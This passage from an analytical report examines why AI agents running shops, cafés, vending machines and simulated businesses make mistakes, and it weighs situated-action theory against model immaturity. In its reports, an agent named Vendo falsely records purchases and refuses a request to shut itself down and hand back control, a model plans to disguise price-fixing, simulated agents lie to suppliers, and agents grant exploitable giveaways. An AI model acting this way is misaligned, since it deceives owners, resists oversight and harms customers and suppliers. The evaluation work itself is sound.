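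By this measure, Luna's and Mona's results are not unusual. The San Francisco shop was still open in September and the Stockholm café in November. If each had an 80% chance of surviving a year, both would survive 64% of the time, so their survival is almost no evidence of good management.

A business also survives more easily when its owner wants it open for reasons other than profit. The café had less than $5,000 of its budget left in May, and revenue from ten purchases a day would hardly cover a barista's wages. Andon Labs has almost certainly put in more money, which is a form of human help. An independent owner in the café's position would probably have had to borrow or close.

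The kinds of mistakes the agents make may be more informative than whether their businesses survive. The agents appear to make many ordinary mistakes and a few that almost no human owner would make. Ordering too many candles is an ordinary error for a new shopkeeper, and plenty of people have opened a boutique with too few customers. But Andon Labs writes that a human would never sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1, which seems right for anyone trying to run a real business. One mistake like that could cost more than months of good decisions had earned.

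### Could a human run the office machine better?

Lukas Petersson said in June 2026 that he doubted humans could run Anthropic's machine much better. He may have been right about profit. An office refrigerator sells a limited number of drinks, so an excellent manager may earn little more than a competent one.

The published evidence does not establish this. Neither company has published results for the same machine under a human manager, and six months earlier the agents still needed people to get them out of awkward deals. MerchantBench is evidence against the claim, since human novices easily beat every agent there.

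The test with *Fortune* journalists also showed a weakness that a careful human would be less likely to have. Lichtenberg reports that the agent, Vendo, wrote in its notes that it had bought items when it had not, then rushed to order everything the night before the conference. Petersson acknowledged that agents do best in simple businesses, but he estimated that AI could run a vending company now, something like Walmart in perhaps two years and health care in perhaps five. The lab's shop and café are far simpler than Walmart, and both were losing money.

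### Who reports the results

Most of the evidence comes from organisations with a stake in the results. Anthropic sells Claude, and it would be good advertising if Claude ran a shop well. Anthropic has published many embarrassing failures, which makes its reports more credible, but it has not published the shop's full financial accounts.

Andon Labs has a more direct interest. Its investor Y Combinator describes the company's aim in the profile *Andon Labs* as "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". The company now offers a platform for this purpose, so it benefits when its agents seem to need little help. Bloomberg reports that the company earns money by testing leading AI labs' technology on real-world tasks. Dramatic failures can help that business because they make testing seem necessary.

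Newspapers want a good story. Barmann admits to serving the lab's interests by giving the shop more publicity. In May, less than a month after the café opened, Landymore's article ran under the headline claim that Gemini was "Inexorably Driving It Out of Business". Tuutti found the café still trading six months later. The journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* who described the machine's losses had worked hard to cause them.

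The trials were also not designed to compare agents with people. Luna and Mona each ran one business, in different countries and on different models. Anthropic says there was no clean break between the two phases of its trial. The trial of fifteen online businesses was better suited to comparison because each model had five attempts under the same rules, but Faisal mentions no human group.

### A fairer comparison

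A trial with shops like Andon Market would be expensive. Suppose 80% of human-run shops survive a year and only 60% of agent-run ones do. Researchers would need about 80 shops in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $100,000 per shop, this would cost $16 million.

Office vending machines would be much cheaper, and each could have a human manager for some months and an agent for others, in random order. This removes most of the differences between locations. The number of machines needed is roughly:

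Machines = (2.8 × spread ÷ difference)²

Here, difference is the average gap in monthly profit that the researchers want to detect, and spread is the standard deviation of that gap across machines. The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the spread is $100 and the difference is $75, about 14 machines would be enough. Researchers can learn little about managing employees from an office machine, so they would still need some matched shops with staff.

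All managers should have the same starting budget, suppliers and spending limits. They should also use the same chat window and the same neutral name, so that customers don't know whether a person or an agent is in charge. Customers who knew might test the agent but not the human. Employees should know whether their manager is a person or an agent, so the comparison could not be completely blind in shops with staff.

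A useful comparison would also include people who manage the business remotely, with only the messages, records and photographs that the agents receive. If they made mistakes like ordering eggs for a kitchen without a stove as often as the agents did, the likely cause would be working remotely. If they rarely did, the agents' judgement would be a better explanation.

Someone with no stake in the result should keep the accounts and charge every manager the market price for help, including the cost of running the models. They should also record who noticed each problem first. An agent that relies on an unpaid engineer to cancel an order would then no longer look cheaper than one that pays $30 to have the shelf checked before ordering.

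## What does the theory of situated action predict about such agents?

The theory of situated action gives some reason to expect that people managing a shop remotely would make some of the same mistakes as the agents. Researchers developed it in the 1980s, partly by watching people struggle with an office machine and partly by building programs and robots that react to their surroundings.

*On rereading* (Duguid, 2013) describes two explanations for why computers fail to deal with people intelligently. They may lack computing power, which faster chips will supply, or the idea behind them may be wrong. The immaturity reading of the shop trials is a version of the first explanation, with better models and scaffolding in place of faster chips. On the situated-limit reading, the mistake is the idea that an agent can run a shop from a description of it.

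### People and a photocopier

Suchman's 1985 thesis *Plans and Situated Actions*, the basis of her 1987 book of the same name, begins by comparing two navigators. A European navigator charts a course before leaving and works to stay on it. A navigator from Truk, an island group in the western Pacific, starts with only a destination and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water against the boat. He can point to the destination at any moment but cannot describe his course. Suchman argues that all purposeful action is essentially like the Trukese navigator's, even when people have made a plan.

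Her main evidence comes from people using a large Xerox photocopier with a computerised help system for the first time. Users told the system what they wanted to copy, and it chose a plan for the job and displayed instructions one step at a time. Each display ended with an action that the copier could detect, such as closing a cover. To choose the next display, the system checked the procedure backwards from the last step until it found something the user still had to do, so it could skip steps that were already complete.

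In one of Suchman's recordings, two users wanted four copies of a multi-page document. They put only the first page in the feeder, instead of all the pages together, and pressed Start. The machine made four copies of that page, and one user asked, "So it made four of the first?" Anyone nearby who knew the copier would have recognised the mistake from that question. The copier could detect paper in the feeder but could not hear the question, and its display showed that the copies were finished.

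The user took this as confirmation and put in the second page. The system was still on the step where she had to empty the feeder, so it displayed an instruction to remove the original. She thought she had already done that, and the job stopped.

Another pair wanted five copies of a bound document and stopped when the machine produced only one. This was expected, because the procedure required a loose copy first, which the machine could then use to make the full set. But the users thought they had made a mistake, and the system could not detect their confusion.

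Suchman concludes that the trouble arose because the users and the machine had unequal access to the situation. The users could draw on everything they saw, said and knew, while the machine had only a few traces of their actions and could interpret those only in fixed ways. Misunderstandings that two people in a room would have cleared up easily could therefore stop the job.

### Plans as maps

Suchman compares a plan to a map. A map can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can see it, and a plan can be vague because the person carrying it out can look around and fill in the details. She considers this vagueness useful and thinks programmers are wrong to treat it as a fault.

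She also doubts that writing more down can remove it. An instruction doesn't rest on a fixed set of assumptions, and spelling out one assumption brings in others. This is a strong reason to doubt that better scaffolding will fix the agents' mistakes. Mona could have learned from an equipment list that the café had no stove for its eggs, but might still not have known whether the oven could cook them or whether the refrigerator had room for 120.

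The argument shows that no description of a café can be complete, but not that running one requires a complete description. A short list of equipment, shelf space and opening hours might prevent most of the expensive mistakes. Philosophy alone can't determine how many would remain, so that has to be measured in trials.

### Robots and a penguin

In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) applied a related idea to robots. Many earlier robots built a central model of their surroundings and used it to plan their movements. Brooks instead gave his robots several layers of control, each linking sensors directly to movement. The lowest layer used sonar to avoid collisions, the next made the robot wander, and a third made it explore. Higher layers could override lower ones, but no layer had a complete model of the robot's surroundings. The robots still moved around ordinary offices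 without supervision.

In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman describe a program they built, also called Pengi, that plays a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. The program has no explicit model of the game's world. It follows rules such as running away when something chases the penguin, and it identifies objects by their current role, such as "the bee that is chasing me". If the bee gives up the chase, that rule stops applying and another applies instead. The penguin's behavior looks planned, although the program only chooses what to do at the current moment.

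Chapman wrote in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that plans are not necessary, or necessarily useful, in activity. His earlier work with Agre, *What are plans for?* (1988), is more moderate. It distinguishes plans that a machine executes, like a computer program, from plans that someone has to interpret, like spoken instructions. The system prompts in the shop trials, such as Mona's, are closer to spoken instructions.

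People also arrange their surroundings so that they have less to work out. *Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) develops formal tools for describing how such habits simplify activity. A shopkeeper who always puts new milk behind old milk doesn't have to remember which carton to sell first. A remote agent gets no benefit from this arrangement unless someone tells it about the milk or enters the dates in a record.

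But reacting to what is present has limits. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, agrees with Brooks that creatures can do a surprising amount without reasoning, but argues that they can get only so far without concepts. Running a shop seems to require concepts. An owner has to order Christmas stock in October and set aside money for rent, and nothing on the shelves in October will prompt either.

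### The reply from Vera and Simon

In *Situated Action* (1993), Vera and Simon defended the older approach, which Herbert Simon had helped to found. It treats intelligence as the work of a physical symbol system, which stores patterns that stand for things, changes and compares them, and uses them to produce actions. Vera and Simon argued that Brooks's robots and Pengi are also symbol systems. The robots turn sonar readings into numbers and act on the results, and Pengi's "the bee that is chasing me" is a symbol just as "that bee" is in ordinary speech.

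They illustrate this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. One program works entirely from goals in its memory and never looks at the pegs, so it fails if someone else moves a disk.

Another program checks the pegs before every move and picks the largest disk that is not yet in place. If something blocks that disk, the program tries to move the largest disk in the way, and so on until it finds a legal move. It needs no stored plan and can resume after any interruption. Yet both programs process symbols, so processing symbols doesn't stop a system from responding to its surroundings.

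Vera and Simon also reject Suchman's account of plans. In her example, a canoeist plans a route through rapids but abandons the plan and relies on skill once in the water. They reply that an expert plans a broad route, steers around obstacles as they appear and then returns to the route. They argue that most plans are strategies of this kind, in which each step depends on current information. But they accept that planning without any feedback works badly.

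Their closest parallel to an AI shop manager is the Fireboss, an agent in a simulation of forest fires in Yellowstone National Park. The Fireboss has a map of the park but no sensors, and it learns everything else from the bulldozers and crews it helps direct. The bulldozers can escape a fire without waiting for orders. If one flees, a plan that relied on its old position fails, and the system has to revise the plan once it learns the bulldozer's new position.

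The Fireboss shows how a manager without sensors can work through others, though it is weaker evidence about real shops because it comes from a simulation. Luna was in a similar position, and its staff sometimes acted without waiting for it, as when they put price tags on the goods.

Vera and Simon also cited real vehicles as reason to doubt that Brooks's approach would extend to harder tasks. The driverless vehicle Navlab used a neural network that could follow a road but could not decide to turn left to reach a destination, so a module with a map made those decisions. The Navlab team's earlier indoor robots, which worked much like Brooks's, failed badly outdoors.

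The most relevant evidence for a café comes from Jill Larkin, whom Vera and Simon cite. Of 100 errors she observed in people brewing coffee, 70 happened because the person could not see something important, such as whether the pot was already full. Being in the room did not help people see what the equipment hid, so a remote agent with a sensor in the pot might do better than a barista without one.

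### The answers in the same issue

*Cognitive Science* published several answers alongside the article in 1993, including Suchman's *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action*, Agre's *The Symbolic Worldview* and Greeno and Moore's *Situativity and Symbols*. According to an editors' introduction to a reprint from *Plans and Situated Actions*, which cites Suchman's response, she does not deny that plans exist or ask AI researchers to give them up. She sees plans as products of action and resources for it, but not as what controls it.

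Suchman and her critics agree that people make plans and depart from them when circumstances require it. They disagree about whether a stored strategy produces the action or is only one of the things a person uses while acting. They differ less in practice, since either side could advise a shop owner to check a plan against conditions in the shop before spending money on it.

Clancey (1993), in *Situated Action*, makes a different objection, arguing that the symbolic approach commits a category error by assuming that structures in the brain are similar in kind to the symbols people read and write. This matters a great deal for psychology but less for the shop trials, because a language model reads and writes symbols regardless of how human brains work, and the shop depends on whether those symbols match what is on its shelves.

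### A strong claim and a weak claim

The theory could support a strong claim, that no planner detached from a situation can act well in it, or a weak claim, that a planner needs rich and timely contact with the situation.

The strong claim goes beyond what these researchers set out to show. They mainly argued about how plans relate to action, and none of them studied remote managers. The claim also seems false, since many people own successful businesses that they rarely visit. A supporter could reply that these owners depend on a capable manager on site, but then they have contact with the business through that manager, which fits the weak claim better.

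The weak claim is much more plausible, and Vera and Simon accept something close to it. They write that real situations are too complex for any internal model to capture fully, so a robot needs continual feedback to correct its model. Almost anyone could agree with this, so the claim becomes useful only when it specifies which contact with the situation an agent lacks and how many mistakes result.

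### Is a language-model agent the kind of planner the theory attacked?

A language-model agent is mostly unlike the copier in form. The copier's designers had fixed every instruction and its meaning before a user arrived. A language-model agent chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again, much like the program that looks at the pegs before every move. It can also interpret remarks that nobody anticipated. If a current model had received the question about the four copies as text, it would probably have inferred that the user had more pages.

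Like the copier, the agent still has limited access to what happens around it. A barista who assumed that Mona knew about the missing stove had no reason to mention it. A current model installed in the copier would have had the same problem if nobody had passed on the user's question.

Communicating in text may be less of a handicap than it seems. Suchman describes a study by Julie Burke in which instructors explained how to assemble a toy water pump. Whether the instructor and learner could respond to each other mattered more than whether they spoke or wrote. Face to face, instructors began with brief descriptions and watched whether these were enough. An agent on Slack could similarly give a short instruction and ask what happened. But a related study found that experts using a keyboard were less likely than those on the telephone to check whether the learner had identified the right part.

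For some businesses, the software is a large part of the situation. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, proposes operating systems and databases as real environments for studying agents. On this view, an agent reading a web shop's order list has as direct access to the orders as a barista has to the cups on the counter. It lacks direct access only to what the software does not record, such as why a visitor left without buying anything.

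Forgetting can also do more harm when an agent works at a distance. Brooks's robots could discard a sensor reading after using it because they could take another. Someone working in the café would probably have noticed a large pile of gloves before ordering more, even with no memory of the earlier order. Mona could not look in the storeroom, so it depended on its context window and records. The situated-limit reading can therefore explain part of a mistake that looks like a pure memory failure.

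### Predictions a shop could test

The weak claim implies that some errors depend on an agent's contact with the shop more than on its general ability. A rough formula shows how:

Local errors = decisions × share that depend on a local fact × share of those facts not recorded × chance that the agent does not ask

Suppose an agent makes 200 decisions a month, and 10% of them depend on a local fact. If 30% of those facts are not in any record, and the agent fails to ask about 80% of the unrecorded ones, it will make about 4.8 local errors a month. If it also makes 20 errors of other kinds, local errors are 19% of the total.

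Now suppose a better model cuts the other errors to five, but the agent asks questions no more often than before. The shop still has 4.8 local errors, now 49% of the total. If the situated-limit reading is right, local errors should become a larger share of all errors as models improve, even as the total falls.

The immaturity reading predicts that a better model will also learn to ask. A capable model might know to ask about any unfamiliar kitchen, even if nothing has made it suspect a problem. If the model failed to ask only 20% of the time, local errors would fall to 1.2 a month without any new cameras or records. The two readings disagree largely about this last factor in the formula, how often the model fails to ask. The table lists the situated-limit reading's predictions, including the one about asking, with results that would count against them.

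| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Errors cluster where local facts matter and nobody has written them down | Agents do just as badly when their records contain every relevant fact |
| A better model with the same poor contact makes almost as many local errors | Local errors fall sharply after a change of model alone |
| Better information and people on the spot help most | Photographs, equipment lists and helpful staff make little difference |
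| Slower reports lead to more errors | Delaying reports by a day has no effect |
| Remote human managers make similar errors | People with the same messages and photographs rarely make them |

A shop could test the second and third predictions together by running an older and a newer model, each with and without extra contact, such as daily photographs and an employee with time to answer questions. If the situated-limit reading is right, the extra contact will reduce local errors more than the newer model does. If both help about equally, each reading is partly right.

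The theory predicts little about concessions. When a customer asks for a discount in a chat and the cost is in the agent's records, the agent already has most of the information it needs to refuse. Forged papers are a partial exception, since someone on site might be able to check them. If an agent loses most of its money through discounts, the weak claim could be true but explain only a small part of the loss.

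These tests also need a definition of "local error" that is fixed in advance. Otherwise, a supporter of the theory could count even Mona's canned tomatoes as a local error, on the grounds that Mona had never seen one of the café's sandwiches. Before the goods arrive, someone should list the facts that each order depends on and note whether the agent could find them in its records. For the eggs, the list would have included whether the café had a way to cook them.

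## Which failures shrank as models and tools improved?

If the situated-limit reading is right, local errors, which depend on facts about the shop, will make up a larger share of an agent's mistakes as models improve. The immaturity and training readings need equally specific predictions, or their supporters could fit either reading to any result.

In an invented example, an agent makes 20 errors a month, and the owner installs a better model but changes nothing else. In the table, the new model halves every kind of error except the one that, under a given reading, is largely independent of general ability.

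| Errors a month | Old model | New model, immaturity reading | New model, training reading | New model, situated-limit reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Concessions | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Local errors | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 14 | 12 |

The shop improves under all three interpretations, so the owner can't tell from a rising bank balance which one is right. The owner has to count each kind of mistake separately.

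| Reading | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Immaturity | A newer model with the same tools makes fewer errors of every kind | One kind stays as common through several generations of models |
| Immaturity | Better tools and procedures help a model that nobody has retrained | The model makes the same errors with them |
| Training | Concessions persist while other errors fall | Concessions fall in step with memory errors |
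| Training | A version trained to hold its price concedes less, with no gain in general ability | That version concedes as often as before |

The immaturity reading also needs a deadline, because a supporter can always say that the next model will fix whatever still goes wrong. Vending-Bench 2 suggests a rough one. Andon Labs' leaderboard has GPT-6 Astra in first place with an average of $15,515, and its trend line for record scores rises by $822 a month. At that rate, agents would need almost five more years to reach the $63,000 that a good human strategy might earn. Progress could be faster, but the reading would be in trouble if scores levelled off far below that figure. (Claude Opus 5 is second on this leaderboard with $11,182, the score that news reports placed in the competitive Arena.)

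### Eight failures over time

| Failure | In 2025 | By late 2026 | Reading favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing below cost | Metal cubes sold at a loss | Much less common in the office shop | Immaturity |
| Missed sales | A $100 offer for Irn-Bru ignored | Two weeks to sell some mugs | None clearly |
| Forgotten orders and rules | Discount codes dropped, then resumed | Rarer in simulations, still common in live trials | Immaturity, in part |
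| False memories | An invented payment account and meeting | Purchases recorded that never happened | None clearly |
| Concessions | Discounts, a free cube, a free PlayStation | A forged letter rejected, simulated refunds withheld | Training, in part |
| Unlawful plans | A security guard at $10 an hour | Price-fixing in simulations | Training, weakly |
| Ignorance of the premises | Coke Zero sold beside free Coke Zero | Eggs for a café without a stove | Situated limit, weakly |
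| Stock nobody wants | Too many metal cubes | Candles, gloves and toilet seat covers | None clearly |

The live trials use models that lag behind the best ones. Luna, for example, still ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). The businesses also became harder to run, since a café depends on many more local facts than an office refrigerator. A failure that occurred with both the refrigerator and the café could still have become rarer in businesses of the same kind.

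Pricing improved the most. In 2025, Anthropic had to instruct Claudius to look up costs before quoting. In MerchantBench, the simulated online shop, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote its own pricing program at the start of a run. Shi and colleagues report that it set each price at 1.7 times the cost or the cost plus 6 yuan, whichever was higher, then rounded up to a price ending in 0.9. An item costing 5 yuan would sell for 11.90 yuan. A companion program checked the lowest margin before anything went on sale. Three of the eight models had the same tools but never ran any code.

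Agents seem no better at avoiding missed sales. The Next Web describes two doctors who tried to buy something at Andon Market in June 2026. Luna was offline, and nobody had authorised the employee to take payment. The doctors then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, its payment links failed, and the mugs they ordered arrived broken. The employee was already in the shop, so a working till and permission to use it would have been enough to make the sale.

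The evidence on memory is mixed. Andon Labs reports that the best models in Vending-Bench 2 use their tools at a steady rate all year without getting worse. But Landymore reports that in Stockholm, Mona ordered too much bread on some days and missed the ordering deadline on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Better scaffolding, such as a daily reminder, could have prevented the missed deadlines.

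False memories have become less bizarre. Claudius recorded a meeting with security that never took place. Vendo, the agent that *Fortune* tested in 2026, recorded purchases it had not made. The newer error may be harder to catch because a false record of a purchase looks routine.

Vendo was firmer than Claudius about who was in charge. Claudius had announced in 2025 that an employee was its new chief executive. Lichtenberg reports that Vendo refused when a *Fortune* staff member asked it to shut itself down and hand control back to a human. Refusing is sensible if any customer can ask, but an owner would want the same request to work, so firmness helps a business only if the agent can tell the owner from everyone else.

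Models went from apparently overlooking the law to knowingly considering breaking it. Claudius seems to have offered its guard less than the minimum wage without checking the law. In 2026, Claude Fable 5 reasoned that price-fixing was illegal and still considered how to disguise it. Knowing the law did not prevent the plan, which is a problem for the view that such failures come from the models' immaturity. Training models to pursue goals may explain it better, although this evidence comes only from simulations.

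Agents could often have avoided buying unwanted stock without being on site. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on the shop floor, according to The Next Web. The order was clearly too large for a handful of employees. Landymore reports that none of the dishes on the café's menu used canned tomatoes, and Mona had written that menu itself.

### Four changes at once

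The office shop's record cannot show why its results improved, because the model, the tools, the prompts and the customers' habits all changed. Counting each as either old or new gives 16 possible combinations, and Anthropic observed only a few of them, one after another.

Giveaways can become rarer because customers try for them less often, which is easy to overlook. Suppose employees make 60 attempts a month to get something free, and 10% succeed. If they get bored and make only 30 attempts, the number of giveaways falls from six to three, even though the agent is as easy to persuade as before. This would be visible in a log of failed attempts but not in a sales record.

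Even a complete list of the changes would not show how much credit belongs to the model and how much to its scaffolding, because the two can affect each other. Shi and colleagues' results for two models from the same family illustrate this. The figures are final net assets in thousands of yuan.

| Model | ReAct, the minimal scaffold | Hermes, with planning and memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 20.7 | 29.4 |
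| Qwen3.7-Max | 20.7 | 59.5 |

Changing only the model made no difference with ReAct, and changing only the scaffold added 8.7 for the Plus model. Changing both added 38.7, so about 30 of the gain came from the combination and can't be credited to the model or the scaffold alone. The size of this effect is uncertain because the three runs of Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes varied widely.

### Changing one thing at a time

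An ablation study changes or removes one part of a system and keeps the rest fixed. Testing several models in the same simulation with the same scaffolding isolates the effect of the model. Adding only information or a procedure, such as a rule to ask the staff before ordering, isolates the effect of the agent's contact with the situation.

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) reports several ablations with a simulated software start-up. Each model starts with $1 million and no customers, and runs the company for 500 days. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients. At the start of each simulated week, the scaffolding clears the model's history except for its instructions and a memory file that the model edits.

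With this scaffolding fixed, newer models did much better. In the best of three runs for each model, Claude Opus 4.7 ended with about $71,000, Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million and Fable 5 with $12.6 million. This is strong evidence that model improvements alone can help, but a best run can overstate how well a model usually does. GPT-5.6 Sol ended one run with $11.3 million and went bankrupt in the other two. Opus 4.7 also ranks above Opus 4.8 in Vending-Bench 2, so the benefit of a newer model depends on the business and the scaffolding.

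Chen and colleagues then kept the models fixed and changed the scaffolding, running Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's programming tools for their own models. Both models took far fewer steps per simulated day and earned less than with the minimal scaffold. The researchers suspect that the tools' instructions focus too much on programming. In MerchantBench, Kimi K2.6 also did slightly worse with Hermes than with ReAct. More elaborate scaffolding is therefore not always better, so "better tools" in the immaturity reading has to mean tools that suit both the model and the job.

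Another ablation cut the run to 50 days, and every model the researchers tested still finished with less than it started with. This suggests that drift over long periods is not the main problem and that the models also make poor decisions over short periods. The evidence is not conclusive, because a start-up that spends money on growth may need more than 50 days to earn it back.

Chen and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 running the company without a competitor. The competitor normally keeps raising customers' expectations, partly in response to the agent's own improvements. The task became much easier without it. The agent had the same access to the company's records either way, so having to adapt to change is a separate difficulty from distance.

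A program with fixed rules ended with $15.8 million, more than any model, though it had an advantage because the researchers tried many settings and reported the best. In *AutoVend*, a simulation of 20 vending machines over 180 days, a rule-based program beat four of five recent models, all except GPT-6.1 Sol. The program used only information that the models could also look up, so lack of access to information does not explain why those four lost.

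The individual mistakes in *AutoVend* support this. Kimi K3 saw that the warehouse held 4,701 items in total and planned 49 deliveries to machines without checking which products were there. The system rejected all 49 because the warehouse did not have enough of the requested products. In another run, the model ordered 80 more units of a product that had not sold for weeks, with 2,158 already in the warehouse. One query would have shown this. So the agents may fail to check even when the answer is in their records, which weakens the case that distance alone explains Mona's mistake with the eggs.

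GLM-5.3-Flash repeated a mistake it had already corrected. It requested four units of a product for each of four machines when only three units were left, then sent those three to one machine. Five days later, it made the same four impossible requests and corrected them the same way. *AutoVend* recommends experiments that require agents to verify the state of the business before acting and that make corrections permanent.

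These ablations are good evidence about models and scaffolding. But none of them varies how much information agents get about a physical place, so they leave the central prediction of the situated-limit reading largely untested.

### Purchase costs and a photograph of the kitchen

Some improvements fit two readings. For example, Anthropic let Claudius see what its purchases cost. A supporter of the immaturity reading would call this a better tool, while a supporter of the situated-limit reading could call it better contact with the shop.

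One way to separate memory aids from better contact with the premises is to check whether the information had already passed through the agent's own messages or had to be supplied by someone or something on site. Supplying the purchase cost is mostly a memory aid, because Claudius had ordered the goods and could have kept a record of the price. A count of the cans left in the refrigerator would be contact. The test doesn't settle cases like a supplier's current price, which Claudius had to look up under Anthropic's required checks, because that information comes from outside the agent's messages but doesn't come from the premises.

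A photograph of the café's kitchen would count as contact, but it might not have prevented the egg order. It would have had to show enough of the room to make clear that there was no stove, and Mona would have had to look at it before ordering and notice that the stove was missing. If the chances of these three steps were 90%, 50% and 80%, the photograph would have had a 36% chance of preventing the order (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8).

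Luna kept mistaking an electrical cover for a coaster in photographs of the shop floor, which suggests that the last step can fail. A written note that the kitchen had a high-speed oven but no stove would probably work better, especially if the ordering tool displayed it every time. Even then, Mona might have used the information poorly and ordered the eggs to cook in the oven, as it later suggested doing.

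### How strong is the case for each reading?

After the first phase, Anthropic predicted that better scaffolding and better models would fix most of Claudius's failures, and weekly losses became rare once it had changed both. This supports the view that the failures came from immature models and tools. But Anthropic also expected stronger prompts and structured reflection to make Claudius less likely to grant discounts, and reporters still talked the improved version into giving everything away.

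By December 2025, Anthropic found that Claudius had become much better at dealing with honest customers, but its eagerness to please still made it easy to exploit. The training explanation predicts this uneven improvement. *E-Commerce Bench* also suggests that commercial skill and resistance to deception can develop separately, since its top earner was among the worst at avoiding fraud.

But a model can also miss a fraud because it lacks the skill to spot one, even if it has no tendency to please. Prompts could also explain why the simulated agents withheld refunds, since they were told to maximise money, while Mona was told to be friendly. Running the same model in a live shop with each prompt would show how much of the difference comes from the prompt.

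The best evidence for the situated-limit reading is that agents still made mistakes about the premises in 2026, when models were far more capable than the first Claudius. But a result from MerchantBench is hard to reconcile with this reading. The three human novices who beat every agent there ran their shops entirely through a dashboard, so they were as far from the goods and customers as the agents were.

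A supporter of this reading could reply that people bring a lifetime of shopping experience to the task. That seems true, but this experience comes from outside the shop, and developers could try to teach a model the same knowledge. The reading treats continual contact with one particular shop as essential, and general shopping experience doesn't provide that. A stronger reply is that an online shop has no kitchen, so MerchantBench gives little indication of how well the same novices would manage a café remotely.

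### What shop records cannot settle

Some observations fit the immaturity reading and the situated-limit reading equally well, however carefully an owner keeps records. For example, local errors will fall if agents begin asking the staff before they order. This could be described as the result of a better model or of better contact through the staff, and both descriptions are correct. The two readings lead to different predictions only if the staff stop answering. On the situated-limit reading, the errors should then return almost in full. On the immaturity reading, a capable agent should find another way to check or put off the order.

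Repeated orders, like Mona's for gloves, have a similar problem. If they stop after an owner adds a stock list, the list has made up for both the agent's poor memory and its inability to see the storeroom.

Concessions are the hardest case to interpret, because developers usually change a model's general ability and its training to please in the same release. If a new model concedes less, the cause could be greater ability, as the immaturity reading holds, or the change in training, as the training reading holds. Only a developer could separate the two effects, by testing two versions of a model that differ only in their training to please in the same shop with the same persistent customers.

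## What do these failures say about strategic action on a larger scale?

A café can absorb the cost of 120 unusable eggs. Such mistakes matter more if they show that agents would also fail at much larger undertakings, such as running a national retail chain or negotiating a trade agreement. The argument that they do has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents cannot keep a small shop coherent.
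2. A larger plan makes the same demands as a shop, but with more opponents, more hidden local facts and slower feedback.
3. An agent that fails at one task will also fail at a harder task that makes the same kinds of demand.
4. Therefore, agents cannot keep a larger plan coherent.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise is open to question.

### Can agents keep a shop coherent?

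The trials support the claim that agents have so far needed people to catch their mistakes even in a small business, but not the stronger claim that agents cannot run one. Anthropic's office shop had mostly profitable weeks by December 2025, and the best models now use their tools steadily throughout a simulated year. Luna did worse, but with a weaker model and a rent that a human owner would also have struggled to pay.

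Newer models also fall short in other ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

If agents need people to catch their mistakes in a shop, they will probably need that help in a larger plan too, but a plan with good supervision could still succeed.

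### What gets harder as a plan grows?

Larger plans attract opponents with more to gain. One reporter sent more than 140 messages to get free snacks from a newsroom machine. If a skilled persuader costs $50 an hour, a $500 games console is worth ten hours of effort and a $1 million contract is worth 20,000 hours, or about ten people working for a year. Opponents with that much to gain could also study an agent's past replies or bribe its employees.

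But large organisations usually give outsiders fewer chances to influence decisions. Someone who wants to change a million-dollar contract normally needs approval from lawyers and a second signatory, whereas the newsroom's customers wrote directly to the agent that set the prices. An agent that is easy to persuade may also be good at persuading others, as the simulated agents that lied to their suppliers showed.

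Hidden local facts do the most damage when the parts of a plan depend on each other. Suppose an agent has a 98% chance of getting each local fact right. It has a 67% chance of getting all 20 facts right in a small plan, but only about a 2% chance of getting all 200 right in a larger one. This would be disastrous for a factory that cannot open until everything works. But if each of the 200 facts concerns a different café in a chain, the agent will make about four mistakes, and the other 196 cafés can open normally.

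A plan's size therefore matters less than how tightly its parts are connected. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, similarly does not count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel.

Slow feedback makes mistakes more expensive. A pricing error that loses $1,000 a day costs $7,000 if the owner notices it after a week and $730,000 after two years. Slow feedback also makes better agents harder to train. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in *MIT Technology Review*, explains that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and maths, where a computer can check the answer. The method is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A shop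 at least produces sales figures every day, so an agent that struggles there is unlikely to do better when results take years.

### Uneven abilities

The argument also assumes that an agent's failure at a small task shows how it would do at a larger one, which is not always true even of people. Ulysses S. Grant failed at farming and in a property business, and was working in his family's leather-goods shop shortly before the American Civil War. During the war he rose to command the Union armies.

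The abilities of AI models are even more uneven. According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore strong evidence of technical skill, but much weaker evidence of how the models would cope with opponents who fight back.

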